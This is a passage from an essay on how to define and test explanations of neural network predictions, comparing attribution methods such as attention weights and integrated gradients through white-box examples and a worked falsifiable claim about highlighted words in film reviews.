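One could try to avoid defining "explanation" by asking which explanations help people most. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention correlates well with measures of importance. They concluded that attention cannot be used as an explanation.

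That conclusion assumes that an explanation is meant to increase trust and reliance. A highlight that reveals the "sleeping" shortcut should make people trust the network less, so it would fail such a test because it is accurate. A company can choose which method to install based on usefulness, provided that it says who will use the explanations and for what, but usefulness can't establish which method describes the network correctly, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random heat maps showed.

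We could also judge methods against a network whose mechanism we already know. Danilevsky and colleagues suggest testing evaluation techniques on white-box models, such as decision trees and sets of rules. *AttributionLab* uses specially designed networks for a similar purpose.

Testing methods on a program we fully understand can expose mistakes. Suppose a program labels a review "negative" if it contains "boring" or "awful" and ignores every other word. A method that says the output depended on "director" is wrong, whether "depended" refers to small changes, erasure or any other definition in this section. But if the review contains both "boring" and "awful", removing either word alone leaves the label unchanged, while removing both changes it. A method that removes one word at a time will score both words zero, and a method that looks for the best pair to remove will choose both. Even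 though we know exactly how the program works, we still have to decide whether an important word is one whose removal would change the label or one that is enough by itself to produce it.

The function *f* = 10*a* + *b* is an even simpler example, because its whole mechanism fits on one line. We can know the mechanism without knowing which facts about it someone is asking for. A method that is accurate on a small, readable model may also be less accurate on a large one. Liu and colleagues found that integrated gradients gained more from extra calculation points on BERT than on the LSTM, which suggests that BERT's output changes less smoothly.

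Scientists often measure a quantity before they define it. People compared thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature, and they could make progress because different thermometers mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter. But attribution methods often disagree about which of two words matters more, and when they do, it isn't clear that they are meant to measure the same thing.

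### A definition for one claim

If a universal definition is neither available nor necessary, researchers could define "explanation" for each task and claim. Luo and colleagues recommend answering four questions before choosing a method: whether the explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model, how much time its users have, what they already know, and which aspects of the problem it should cover. The answers establish what users need, but comparing methods also requires a claim that could turn out to be false.

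Here is how such a statement might look for a highlight method that marks five words in a film review:

- *Target.* The highlight explains why this network gave this review its label, not why the label is correct.
- *User.* It is for a developer who has a minute per review and is looking for words that the network shouldn't rely on.
- *Method.* Integrated gradients scores every word, using 20 steps from the review to all-zero embeddings. The five words with the highest scores form the highlight.
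- *Claim.* Replacing the embeddings of these five words with zeros lowers the probability of the predicted label by at least 90% as much as doing so to any other five words.
- *Test.* A program searches for five words that cause a larger fall. The claim fails for a review if the highlight's fall is less than 90% of the largest one found.
- *Scope.* The score is the share of claims that survive this search on 300 English film reviews that the network did not see in training.
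- *Not claimed.* The highlight doesn't show how the five words rank among themselves, whether each of them is necessary, what other replacements would do, or how the network computed its output.

Suppose erasing the marked words lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.98 to 0.58, a fall of 0.40. If the largest fall the program finds for any other five words is 0.42, the claim holds so far, since 0.40 is about 95% of 0.42. If it finds five words that cause a fall of 0.50, the claim is false. A review of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five, so the search can refute the claim but usually can't prove it.

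The developer can run the same test on other methods. If using attention weights to choose the five words gives a worse result, attention weights are a poorer way to find words that matter when erased together. The test can support that conclusion, but not the much broader claim that "attention is not explanation".

The statement's choices of five words and 90% are arbitrary, so a careful comparison would try other values. All-zero embeddings are also unlike the network's usual input, which may distort the results. A developer who cares about ordinary changes in wording should write a second statement that uses substitute words instead of zeros, and run the comparison again.

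If the same method performs best both times, the developer can use it without deciding which definition is better. The developer can also discard a method that does no better than random marks on every test that anyone has a reason to run. Liu and colleagues' argument matters most when the methods rank differently on different tests, as happened in their experiments, because calling one method better then requires specifying what it is better at.
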